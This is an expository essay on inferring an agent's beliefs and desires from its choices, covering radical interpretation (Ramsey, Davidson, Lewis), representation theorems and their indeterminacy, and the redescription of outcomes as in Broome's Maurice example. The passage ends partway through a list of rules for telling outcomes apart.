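# Inferring an agent's preferences from behaviour: charitable interpretation against predictive fit

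## The problem of reading preferences from behaviour

People work out what others want largely by watching what they do. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and, more recently, machine learning researchers have tried to turn this skill into an explicit method, and any such method has to allow for agents making mistakes. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Buchak gives the example of a woman who generally gets up at seven to go for a run but occasionally oversleeps. Most observers would say that she prefers to exercise in the morning. On the days she stayed in bed, she may have wanted sleep more than the run, or she may have wanted the run as much as ever and failed to act on that preference. An observer would see the same behaviour in either case.

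### Beliefs, desires and the trade between them

An interpreter is anyone who infers what an agent believes and wants from its behaviour and circumstances. The interpreter may be the neighbour, an economist with purchase records, or an imaginary being with unlimited information. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it to be true. A preference ranks one option above another. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by what a person would choose, but Buchak reports that most philosophers now think the connection between preference and choice is looser. The runner's case suggests why. If staying in bed is the same thing as preferring to stay in bed, she can never fail to do what she prefers, and the definition removes the neighbour's question without answering it.

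Beliefs and desires come in degrees. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes something, and a utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent wants an outcome. The zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so only comparisons of the differences between utilities are meaningful. An interpretation is a complete assignment of beliefs and desires to an agent, together with an account of how they lead to action.

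One act fits many interpretations, because a change in the assumed belief can make up for a change in the assumed desire. Another of Buchak's examples is a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that carrying it lowers her utility by 1 unit whatever the weather, that a soaking lowers it by *w* units, and that her credence in rain is *p*. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her expected loss is *p* × *w*, so she does better to take it whenever *p* × *w* is greater than 1. If she takes it, she might think rain quite likely and mildly dislike a soaking (*p* = 0.5, *w* = 3), or think rain unlikely and dread a soaking (*p* = 0.1, *w* = 15). Her choice fits both interpretations equally well, since *p* × *w* is 1.5 in each case.

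Watching an agent for longer may not reveal her preferences. Suppose she takes an umbrella whenever the forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of rain. If she believes the forecast, she takes it when she thinks rain is at least 50 per cent likely, so a soaking must be about twice as bad for her as carrying the umbrella. If she thinks forecasters exaggerate and privately halves every figure, she takes it when she thinks rain is at least 25 per cent likely, so a soaking must be about four times as bad. Both interpretations predict the same choice for every forecast. An interpreter needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as what she would bet on rain while sitting indoors.

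The runner's missed mornings also have more than one possible explanation. She may have wanted extra sleep, or she may have believed that the path was icy or that it was Sunday. She may also have missed them through carelessness or weakness of will, without any change in what she believed or wanted.

### Why charity, fit and parsimony come apart

Interpreters use three criteria to choose among possible interpretations. Charity is the rule that, other things equal, an interpretation should make the agent reasonable, though philosophers disagree about what counts as reasonable. Fit is how closely an interpretation matches behaviour, including behaviour the interpreter has not yet seen. Parsimony is the preference for fewer or simpler assumptions. All three often favour the same interpretation, which is why everyday interpretation feels easy, but they don't in the case of the oversleeping runner.

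Suppose a woman runs most mornings but stays in bed on a few. One interpreter decides that she did what she most wanted every morning, and that her desire for sleep surged on exactly the mornings when she stayed in bed. This interpretation is as charitable as possible, since it attributes no error to her, and it fits the record perfectly. But it needs a new surge for each missed run and can't predict the next one. A second interpreter attributes to her a steady desire to run and explains the missed mornings as carelessness. This interpretation is much simpler and slightly less charitable, and it leaves a few mornings that the desire doesn't account for.

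A third observer might notice that she mostly oversleeps after working late, and write that down as a short rule. The rule is simple and may predict her behaviour better than either interpretation, but it leaves open the neighbour's question of whether, after a late night, she wants to run and fails or would rather sleep. Better fit alone will not settle this, because both answers are compatible with the rule.

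### From Ramsey to Lewis

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, took up the problem of separating belief from desire in 1926. His interest was in belief. According to Buchak, the prevailing view was that degrees of belief had no place in a philosophical theory unless someone could measure them in behaviour. Ramsey replied that beliefs guide action, so the strength of a belief shows in how far a person would act on it. If someone does not care in itself whether a coin lands heads or tails, and does not mind which result wins her a prize, she must think the two equally likely, however much or little she wants the prize. Ramsey showed how to recover both credences and utilities from choices of this kind. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson describes the obstacle Ramsey overcame, which is that an observer has only a simple preference to go on,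 and this is "the resultant of two unknowns".

Ramsey's method involved some charity from the start. It works only if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, and Ramsey assumed that they are. He was measuring attitudes and did not set out to check whether people meet this standard.

Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) posed a parallel problem about language, which he called radical translation. A linguist has to translate a language entirely unknown to outsiders, using what its speakers say and do in various circumstances. The linguist, too, faces two unknowns, since a speaker assents to a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes. The linguist can therefore defend any bad translation by attributing a strange enough belief to the speaker. Quine's safeguard was that, beyond a certain point, a faulty translation is more likely than a foolish speaker.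 He also balanced charity against parsimony. He wanted the translator to favour translations that give people sensible beliefs, or at least beliefs that suit their observed way of life, but not to complicate the grammar unduly to get them, because the speakers had to be able to learn the language.

Donald Davidson, who had worked on decision theory before he turned to meaning, introduced the term "radical interpretation" in 1973 for the wider task of working out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, Davidson (1974) explains that the interpreter cannot work these out one at a time, because evidence that already included detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs and intentions would assume much of what the interpreter is trying to find out. His model for working out meanings and beliefs together was Ramsey's treatment of belief and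 desire.

Critics, among them Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, objected that neither field linguists nor children learn a language in this way. Davidson agreed that real interpreters make endless assumptions about the people they meet, but he meant only to show what makes thought and language interpretable at all. He also compared interpretation with fitting a curve to a set of points, except that an interpreter uses her own standards of rationality to gauge somebody else's, while a physicist's subject matter has no standards of its own. On this view an interpreter cannot first establish the best fit and add charity afterwards, because without some charity there are no beliefs or desires to fit.

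Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, poses the problem in an extreme form. An interpreter knows every fact about a man named Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his whole physical history, and how all these things depend on one another. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means, and must work all of it out. Lewis counts the movement of Karl's fingers along certain paths as behaviour, but not his signing a cheque, because signing a cheque involves an intention. By the same standard, the position of the runner's body at half past seven is evidence, but "she decided to lie in" is already an interpretation.

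Lewis offered six constraints on a solution, two of which bear directly on attitudes. His Principle of Charity has the interpreter represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, allowing for the life he has led. His Rationalization Principle has the interpreter assign attitudes that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Charity in the broad sense used above covers both. Lewis also thought that Davidson's approach relied too heavily on language. He preferred to work out beliefs and desires first, from all behaviour, including speech, and then the meanings of words. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had put the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

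### Finding out what someone wants, and what makes it true

The runner's neighbour could ask her what she wants, find out whether she sets a second alarm, or notice whether she is annoyed with herself at breakfast. These are ways to answer the epistemic question of how to find out what someone wants. Lewis was asking the metaphysical question of what makes it true that someone wants something, or, as he put it, "how do the facts determine these facts?" The all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising this second question. The question rests on Lewis's assumption that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believe or want.

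Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that belief is objective, but that an observer can discern it only by using a certain strategy of prediction. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer. He thinks we need not choose between treating belief as an internal matter that outsiders can guess well or badly, like carrying a virus, and treating it as something like style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be correctly interpretable as having them.

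The status of charity depends on which question is at issue. For the neighbour, charity is a rule of thumb, probably a good one, though it could mislead him about a runner who is less sensible than she looks. For an interpretationist, it is part of what it is to have desires. On Lewis's view, even a careless person can have desires, and Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that Lewis is commonly misread as denying this. Lewis held that belief and desire are defined by their roles in commonsense psychology and that those roles are mainly rational ones, but they require only the approximate rationality that ordinary people manage, which a runner who misses the odd morning easily has.

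A more stubborn difficulty, raised by Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, is that several people with different desires, beliefs and evidence, each interpreting the same woman charitably, will reach different conclusions about her. If the question is epistemic, about how we can know what she wants, they merely disagree and may look for more evidence. If it is metaphysical, about what makes it true that she wants it, the problem is more serious, because the constraints on interpretation were supposed to fix the answer. If she has a definite desire that all the physical facts and constraints together leave open, the account has failed to explain what having that desire consists in.

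### Judging, interpreting and predicting

Much of the confusion about mistakes arises because people use the same mathematics for different purposes. Decision theory centres on maximising expected utility, which means choosing the act whose possible outcomes have the highest total utility when each is weighted by the agent's credence in it. Buchak distinguishes three uses of this idea. Normative theorists ask whether a person's preferences are as they should be. Interpretive theorists assume that they more or less are, and infer the beliefs and desires behind them. Descriptive theorists, who usually work in psychology or economics, want a model that predicts what people will choose, so they drop expected utility where people reliably depart from it.

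The interpretive use seems to imply that only people who maximise expected utility are intelligible, but real people often fail to maximise it and are plainly intelligible. Buchak's solution is to make sense of a person's preferences as a whole. The interpreter looks for the closest fully consistent set of preferences and infers the person's beliefs and desires from that set. The runner's consistent counterpart gets up every day, so the interpreter concludes that the runner wants to run and that on some mornings she fails to do what she wants. Buchak argues that the counterpart's desires count as the runner's own because to act is to aim at taking the means to one's ends, and someone can aim at this and fail. But "closest" could mean the set that changes the fewest of her actual preferences, the one that keeps the values she would endorse with a clear head, or the one that agrees best with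 other facts about her, such as what she says.

Suppose the runner oversleeps every Monday. A predictor should include this pattern in the model because it improves the predictions. If she curses the clock each week and goes to bed early on Sundays to no effect, an interpreter should explain the pattern as a failure to act on her desires, and leave the desires themselves unchanged. If she looks forward to the lie-in, the interpreter should add a desire for it. The predictor can use the same model in both cases.

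Buchak's example of a car buyer, adapted from the statistician Leonard Savage, shows what the judge needs from the interpreter. The buyer will pay $200 more for a car with a radio, but if the car came without a radio, he would not pay $200 to have one installed. A predictor records both choices. A judge can see that they conflict, but without an interpretation can say little more than that at least one must change. Suppose the closest consistent buyer would rather have the $200 than the radio. Then the choice in the showroom is the mistake, and correcting it would make the buyer's behaviour match what he already wants. He could also become consistent by keeping that choice and changing the others, but then he would have to want the radio more than he does now.

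Prediction and explanation overlap more than this division suggests, and Buchak herself calls the contrast between them too coarse. José Luis Bermúdez holds that one theory has to both predict and explain, and Dennett attributes rational beliefs and desires to agents in order to predict what they will do. Findings about prediction can also undermine an interpretation. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, people who had been led to expect a certain sum treated anything below it as a loss, and their preferences over total amounts of money shifted to match. An interpreter can describe this shift as a distortion of stable underlying desires, but if people's apparent desires keep changing with the way a choice is presented, there may be no stable ones to find.

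## Deriving beliefs and desires from consistent choices

The easiest agent to interpret is one who never makes a mistake, because the interpreter can take every choice at face value. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules, called axioms, an interpreter can use those preferences to work out numerical credences and utilities for her and describe her as maximising expected utility. The theorems differ in what they require of the agent and in how many different descriptions of her they allow.

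### Ramsey's method with numbers

Ramsey sketched an early theorem of this kind in 1926, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs the method behind it. The method starts with the coin already described. If a woman prefers tea to nothing and does not mind whether heads or tails wins her the tea, her credence in heads must be 0.5.

Bradley points out that people are rarely completely indifferent to an event. Anyone who has bet on heads, for example, cares about the result. But the method requires only the weaker condition that how the coin lands does not affect how much the agent wants the drinks.

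The interpreter can then use the coin to measure utility. He sets u(tea) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss for tea or nothing. Then u(coffee) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If she is also indifferent between water for certain and a coin toss for coffee or nothing, u(water) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. By repeating this step, he can measure her desire for anything between nothing and tea as finely as he likes, and he can extend the scale beyond them in the same way.

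With utilities in hand, the interpreter can measure her credence in events that are not coin tosses. Suppose she is indifferent between water for certain and the gamble "tea if it rains, otherwise nothing". If *q* is her credence in rain, the gamble is worth *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0, and water is worth 0.25, so *q* = 0.25. In general, her credence in an event is

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and is indifferent between a sure thing and a gamble that gives one prize if an event happens and a less preferred prize if it fails. The probability the agent assigns to the event is then (utility of the sure thing − utility of the prize if the event fails) / (utility of the prize if it happens − utility of the prize if it fails).

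The value of this fraction does not depend on the arbitrary scale. If the interpreter had started with u(tea) = 100 and u(nothing) = 20, he would have found u(coffee) = 60 and u(water) = 40, and her credence in rain would still be (40 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.25.

Ramsey's axioms require that the woman can rank any two prospects, that her rankings are transitive (if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water), and that for any two prospects there is another halfway between them in value. He also assumed that people act to bring about the best expected consequences, and called this assumption "a useful approximation to the truth". Bradley defends him by arguing that measuring any quantity requires some theory of how it behaves. Ramsey expected only modest precision from the method, and declined to work out the details because, he wrote, it would be like "working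 out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

### What the later theorems assume and how much they settle

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the version most familiar to economists in 1944. Their agent ranks lotteries whose probabilities she already knows, such as bets on a roulette wheel. If her preferences satisfy their axioms, she maximises the expected value of some utility function *u*, which is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Any other function that represents her preferences in this way has the form *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0, so only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The theorem derives only her desires, because the interpreter supplies the probabilities.

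Leonard Savage (1954) derived both credences and utilities. As Buchak explains, he treated an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette, for example, leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and to a ruined omelette if it is rotten. If an agent's preferences among such acts satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one set of credences fits them, together with utilities that are unique up to a positive affine transformation. However, she must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that would give her a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg were rotten.

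Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in 1965 by having the agent rank propositions, which he suggested thinking of as items of news. She might rather learn that tomorrow will be sunny than that it will be wet. Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the proof. They require a stock of propositions that the agent can divide without end into more specific ones, but no impossible acts. Their result is also less definite than Savage's. If credences *p* and utilities *u* fit the agent's preferences, so do

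*p′*(X) = *p*(X) × (*c* × *u*(X) + *d*)

*u′*(X) = (*a* × *u*(X) + *b*) / (*c* × *u*(X) + *d*)

for any constants that meet three conditions: *ad* − *bc* is positive, *c* × *u*(X) + *d* is positive for every proposition X that has some credence, and *c* × *u*(X) + *d* equals 1 when X is a tautology, a proposition that is true whatever happens. When *c* is 0, this reduces to the ordinary change of scale and the credences stay the same. Otherwise the credences change too.

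The table gives two interpretations of a woman's attitudes to tomorrow's weather, both of which assign utility 0 to a tautology. The second comes from the first with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 1.

| Weather | Credence, first interpretation | Utility, first interpretation | Credence, second interpretation | Utility, second interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
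| Cloud | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

She thinks cloud more likely than sun on the first interpretation and less likely on the second. Yet both interpretations rank every piece of news about the weather the same way, including mixed news such as "it will be sunny or cloudy". In each row, credence multiplied by utility is the same on both interpretations (0.6, 0 and −0.6), and her preferences do not determine how to divide that product into its two factors. This freedom would disappear if her utilities had no limit in either direction, because *c* would then have to be 0. But *Radical interpretation and decision theory* questions whether anyone's desires are unbounded, and it would be odd to make unbounded desires a condition for having desires at all.

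### What a consistent agent's choices leave open

Savage's theorem removes this freedom partly by assumption. The last step of Ramsey's method assumed that tea is worth as much to the woman in wet weather as in dry. Suppose instead that her credence in rain is 0.5, and that every drink has half its former utility in wet weather and one and a half times its former utility in dry. The gamble "tea if it rains, otherwise nothing" is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Water is worth 0.125 in wet weather and 0.375 in dry, for an average of 0.25. She is still indifferent between them, and all her other choices stay the same.

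Decision theorists call utilities of this kind state-dependent. Elliott's paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general recipe. The interpreter picks a new credence for each state and multiplies the utilities in that state by the old credence divided by the new one. Here the multipliers are 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for rain and 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for dry weather. Any other credence in rain strictly between 0 and 1 would work equally well. For example, a credence of 0.9 gives multipliers of about 0.28 and 7.5.

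Savage's axioms require an agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, but they allow her to care more about those outcomes in some states than in others. A woman would violate the axioms if she preferred tea to coffee in the rain and coffee to tea in the dry, but not if she simply cared less about all drinks when it rained. Savage obtains a unique set of credences because he considers only utilities that are the same in every state. This simplification is reasonable for drinks, and parsimony favours it, but it is sometimes plainly wrong. Money may be worth far less to a woman if she remains gravely ill than if she recovers, so the odds at which she would bet on her recovery depend on this difference as well as on her credence.

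The philosopher Lyle Zynda identified another gap in 2000. He kept the utilities but changed both the credences and the rule for combining them with utilities. In his example, each credence *p* becomes 9*p* + 1, so certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. The woman's credence in rain becomes 3.25 and her credence in dry weather 7.75. These are not probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11 while certainty is 10. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by its credence, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. The gamble on rain is then worth 3.25 × 1 − 1 = 2.25, and water for certain is worth 10 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.25. Every option is worth nine times its old expected utility, so the ranking is the same and no choice could show which rule she follows.

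This may be more than a change of notation, like switching from metres to feet. Zynda proposed that the only real features of a person's credences are those that every workable description shares. He concluded that only their order is real, so there is a fact about whether she thinks rain more likely than snow but none about how much more likely. In *Rejecting Representationalism* (published in revised form in 2011), Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. Nobody needs to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney as the likelier alien would take a moment. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain the difference in effort, but the order of a person's credences doesn't include how far apart they are.

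*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers a less drastic test of whether two decision theories are equivalent. The length of two rods laid end to end is normally the sum of their lengths. A physicist could replace every length *m* with 10 to the power *m* and multiply instead of adding. She would have to rewrite her laws, but she would be describing the same rods. Elliott treats two decision theories as equivalent in this way when an interpreter can translate each credence into a corresponding credence and each utility into a corresponding utility, one number at a time, without changing any preference. Both theories must also allow any credences to be combined with any utilities.

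Zynda's example passes this test because a credence of 0.25 always becomes 3.25, whatever it is a credence in, and the utilities don't change. The state-dependent interpretation of the tea drinker fails because tea's single utility of 1 becomes 0.5 when it rains and 1.5 when it's dry. By this test, Zynda described the same mind in a second way, while the state-dependent interpretation describes a different mind that makes the same choices. That seems right, and it makes state-dependence the more serious problem for an interpreter.

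Caution raises a similar problem. In rank-dependent theories, developed by Buchak and others, an agent can give a good outcome less weight than her credence in it. A woman who weights good outcomes by the square of her credence in them, and whose credence in rain is 0.5, gives the tea a weight of 0.25. If all her other credences are adjusted to match, she makes exactly the same choices as the original tea drinker. An interpreter who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she doubts that it will rain or is wary of gambling on it.

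### Being describable as a maximiser and being one

Meacham and Weisberg's main objection is that someone may not be an expected utility maximiser even if an interpreter can describe her as one. This would apply even if the theorems gave a single answer. They note that a bank's cash machine can be described as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and then acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities while keeping his old preferences. An interpreter who applied the theorem would still assign Holmes his original credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

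Connecting the numbers with the person's actual beliefs and desires requires an assumption, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that every candidate is either unjustified or uninteresting. If the assumption is a factual claim about people, it conflicts with the evidence, because people regularly break the axioms and rival theories predict their choices better. Belief is also connected with much besides choice. For example, someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. Restricting the claim to people who satisfy the axioms avoids the contrary evidence, but only because so few people satisfy them that there is hardly any evidence about such people.

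The alternative is to define credence and utility as whatever numbers the theorem yields. Then most people have neither, and advice to maximise expected utility is pointless, because anyone who has credences and utilities in this sense already maximises it.

An interpretationist has a partial answer. She holds that Holmes's attitudes are whatever a correct interpretation assigns to him, so she can deny that he could take on Moriarty's whole outlook without changing how he is disposed to act. But this answer assumes that his choices pick out a correct interpretation. If the same choices fit both a credence in rain of 0.25 and one of 0.5, she needs something other than choices to decide between them.

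### A trilemma for the all-knowing interpreter

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use this difficulty to argue against Lewis and Davidson. They read both as relying on the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem to explain how an interpreter who knows only physical facts could discover what someone believes and wants. They argue that any existing theorem will do at least one of three things: leave the answer open, fail to apply to ordinary people, or require information the interpreter cannot have.

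The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem makes comparatively weak assumptions about the agent and does not determine a unique set of beliefs and desires. In one example, a woman considers two propositions: that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and the same with Copenhagen in place of London. Presumably she believes one more strongly than the other. But because she would welcome both, the interpreter can fit all her preferences equally well with credences that make the London proposition more probable or with credences that make the Copenhagen proposition more probable.

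The consequences for Davidson are worse, because his interpreter uses credences to interpret a speaker's words. He must work out which sentences she holds true and then translate them so that as many as possible come out true. Suppose she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5. If one acceptable set of credences gives 0.6 to one sentence and 0.4 to another, and a second set reverses the figures, the interpreter doesn't know which sentence to make true.

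Moving to Savage's theorem would help, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that no real person comes close to meeting its demands. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that the agent needs to rank only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state. Even so, such an act would need to have the same outcome whether a meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. An interpretationist who relied on this theorem would have to hold that anyone without preferences about such acts has no beliefs. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, is less troubled by this requirement. He observes that it is mild for an agent who cares about only two or three outcomes, though he grants that most people care about many more.

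Other theorists have kept Jeffrey's framework and added to it. James Joyce added facts about which propositions the agent is more confident in, without deriving them from preferences. This gives a unique set of credences, but it assumes facts about the agent's confidence, which the interpreter was supposed to discover. Richard Bradley added preferences between conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An experimenter can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no offer would reveal which of the two conditionals she prefers.

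To ask the woman, the interpreter would have to understand her word for "if". Davidson had the same worry about Ramsey's method, which works only if she understands the offer "tea if it rains".

### Whether Lewis needed the theorems

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson expect the reply that an interpreter could use Lewis's Principle of Charity to choose among the remaining interpretations. They answer that applying the principle requires knowledge the interpreter does not yet have. To judge whether someone's beliefs are reasonable given her evidence, the interpreter must already know what her evidence was and what she believed before she received it.

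Elliott reads Lewis differently. He does not discuss the trilemma, but he argues that Lewis's theory never relied on a representation theorem. On his reading, Lewis's interpreter matches whole systems of belief and desire to whole physical states, and judges each match both by how well it fits the typical causes and effects of those states and by how reasonable the attitudes are. The interpreter uses decision theory to describe how beliefs and desires typically lead to action. If this is right, charity applies from the beginning, rather than as a check on credences and utilities already derived from preferences.

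The theorems also need different facts about choice from those Lewis allows. His interpreter knows what Karl does, and what he would have done if he had seen and heard different things. The theorems need a complete ranking of options, including options Karl would never choose. Suppose he could go out for Thai food, go out for Italian, or do any of a hundred other things. To find out how he ranks the 83rd and 84th of these, an interpreter would have to know which he would choose if they were the only two available.

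Elliott argues, against a common assumption in economics, that such a choice would not reveal the preference Karl has now. Karl would act differently only if he believed that his other options were gone. To believe that only these two remained, he would have to revise much of what he thinks about how the world works, and his choice would reflect the revised beliefs. Elliott accepts that small restrictions are harmless. A café running out of coffee doesn't change anyone's view of the world, so Ramsey's method may work well enough for drinks, but it does not extend to everything a person believes and wants.

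Elliott also defends Lewis's argument that evidence and choices don't determine an agent's beliefs and desires. Suppose three possible worlds differ only in ways that don't affect anything Karl will ever perceive or do. One interpretation gives them credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. The credence-weighted average value is 7 in both cases, so Karl would behave identically on either interpretation, whatever he perceived. The only way to choose between them is Lewis's solution, which is to ask which attitudes would be more reasonable for someone who has lived Karl's life.

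If Elliott is right, faults in the representation theorems do not refute Lewis, though they still count against Davidson, who built explicitly on the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem. But Lewis's position is no easier to defend. On Elliott's account, choices determine even less about an agent's beliefs and desires than the theorems suggest, so charity has to determine the rest. Elliott acknowledges that Lewis gave little argument that charity could do this.

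### Preferences as choices or as mental states

These problems arise because philosophers usually take credences and utilities to describe a mind. Many economists instead follow Samuelson in defining preference by choice, and treat utilities and probabilities as a convenient summary of many choices. On this view, a credence in rain of 0.25 and one of 0.5 with adjusted utilities summarise the same behaviour, and neither is more correct. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that an interpretationist cannot avoid the problems this way, because she wants to know what people actually believe and desire.

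Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the economists about decision theory but remains interested in minds. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each day. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. If he modelled her choices with only two outcomes, "coffee" and "tea", her strict preference would reverse overnight. To make her preferences consistent, he must describe the outcomes in more detail, including the meeting, the caffeine, how nice the tea is and whether she is short of time.

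Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to such detailed combinations. The coffee drinker may have reached for the coffee on an ordinary morning without weighing anything. She likes the taste of coffee and wants to be calm before meetings. These attitudes explain her behaviour, and they concern much simpler things than the outcomes in the model. Treating the model's preferences as mental states adds a further layer of attitudes that explains nothing more. It also limits the theory to agents who have such attitudes, whereas researchers have applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons.

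Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, reply that preferences in a successful model play the role of desires and therefore are desires. Thoma answers that in ordinary explanations the simpler attitudes play this role. She extends the argument to utilities and probabilities, since these too apply to the detailed outcomes.

Her view suits someone who only wants to predict what the coffee drinker will choose. An interpreter who wants to know what the drinker likes also has to infer her taste for coffee and her wish to be calm from the pattern of her choices. Thoma thinks a decision-theoretic model can help by showing which features of the options make a difference to those choices. But the flatmate has to decide for himself that coffee before an important meeting is a different outcome from coffee on any other day, and the axioms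 contain no rule for when to draw such distinctions.

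## Deciding how finely to describe the options

Redescription means dividing outcomes more finely to make choices consistent, as the flatmate did with the coffee. This is often the right way to understand a person, but an interpreter can use it to make any choices look consistent, so he needs some idea of when to stop.

### Maurice's circle

The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Broome, and Buchak uses it to introduce the problem. Maurice chooses between two holiday options at a time. He prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward.

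These preferences are circular, so no utilities fit them. Home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher one than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher one than home. An interpreter who requires transitive preferences has to count at least one of the choices as a mistake, although Maurice has an understandable reason for each.

His reasons also suggest a solution. Staying at home is cowardly only if he is turning down the mountains, so the interpreter can split "home" into two outcomes and assign utilities like these:

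| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

Maurice now chooses the option with the higher utility each time (3 over 2, 2 over 1 and 1 over 0), and there is no longer a cycle.

But the table also implies that Maurice prefers the first version of home to the second. Nobody could offer him that choice, because if both options were to stay at home, he would not be turning down Rome or the mountains. Broome calls preferences of this kind non-practical. Decision theory requires them anyway, because it assumes that an agent can rank any two options. If Maurice is indifferent between the two versions of home, they have the same utility and his preferences are circular again.

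Buchak points out that theorists disagree about who settles such preferences. Some think Maurice does, so an interpreter could ask him whether he would feel worse about a week at home after turning down the mountains than after turning down Rome. Others let the interpreter fill in whatever preference makes the rest of Maurice's preferences consistent.

### What unlimited splitting costs

If the interpreter may fill in these preferences freely, and every outcome may include the alternative that the agent rejected, then any record of what an agent chose from each pair of options is consistent. A choice between *x* and *y* has two possible outcomes, "*x*, having turned down *y*" and "*y*, having turned down *x*", and neither can result from a choice between any other pair. The interpreter can therefore give the outcome she chose from each pair a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0, which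 means she maximised utility every time. The proof extends to longer menus if each outcome includes the whole menu, and to someone who chooses differently from the same menu on Monday and Tuesday if each outcome also includes the day.

Describing the options this finely leaves the interpreter unable to predict anything. Three options make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible records of Maurice's choices. If home is a single outcome, six of these are consistent and two are cycles. An interpreter who has seen him choose home over Rome and Rome over mountaineering can therefore predict that he will choose home over mountaineering. That prediction is wrong, but the interpreter can learn from the error that he has missed something about Maurice. If every outcome includes the rejected alternative, all eight records are consistent and the first two choices imply nothing about the third,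 which is an extreme form of overfitting.

When the options are gambles, the interpreter also can no longer infer what the agent believes, much as with state-dependent utilities. If tea won by betting on rain counts as a different outcome from tea won by betting on dry weather, her bets fit almost any credence in rain. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the general argument in a blog post, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. The interpreter can choose any credences he likes, give the gambles any scores that match the agent's preference order, and then pick utilities that make each gamble's expected utility equal to its score.

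An interpretive theorist might welcome this result, since it makes it quite safe to assume that people maximise expected utility. Buchak objects that the interpreter can then no longer distinguish someone who tries to maximise expected utility but makes mistakes from someone with a different aim. She adds that the interpreter learns very little about the agent's mind, because so many incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit the choices.

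The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* that any behaviour should be compatible with expected utility theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. His earlier post, *Localism in decision theory*, adds that hardly anyone believes choices alone could determine what a person believes and wants. Lewis, for example, also relied on what Karl, the person he was interpreting, had seen and heard. An interpreter who wants limits could put them directly on desires, for example by refusing to attribute a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217.

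Schwarz is right that the formula for expected utility doesn't have to limit which distinctions between options count. But an interpreter still has to set limits, by deciding which distinctions a person could plausibly care about.

### Three rules for telling outcomes apart

Philosophers have proposed three rules for when two outcomes may count as different. Broome allows it if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier allows it if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Philip Pettit allows it if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

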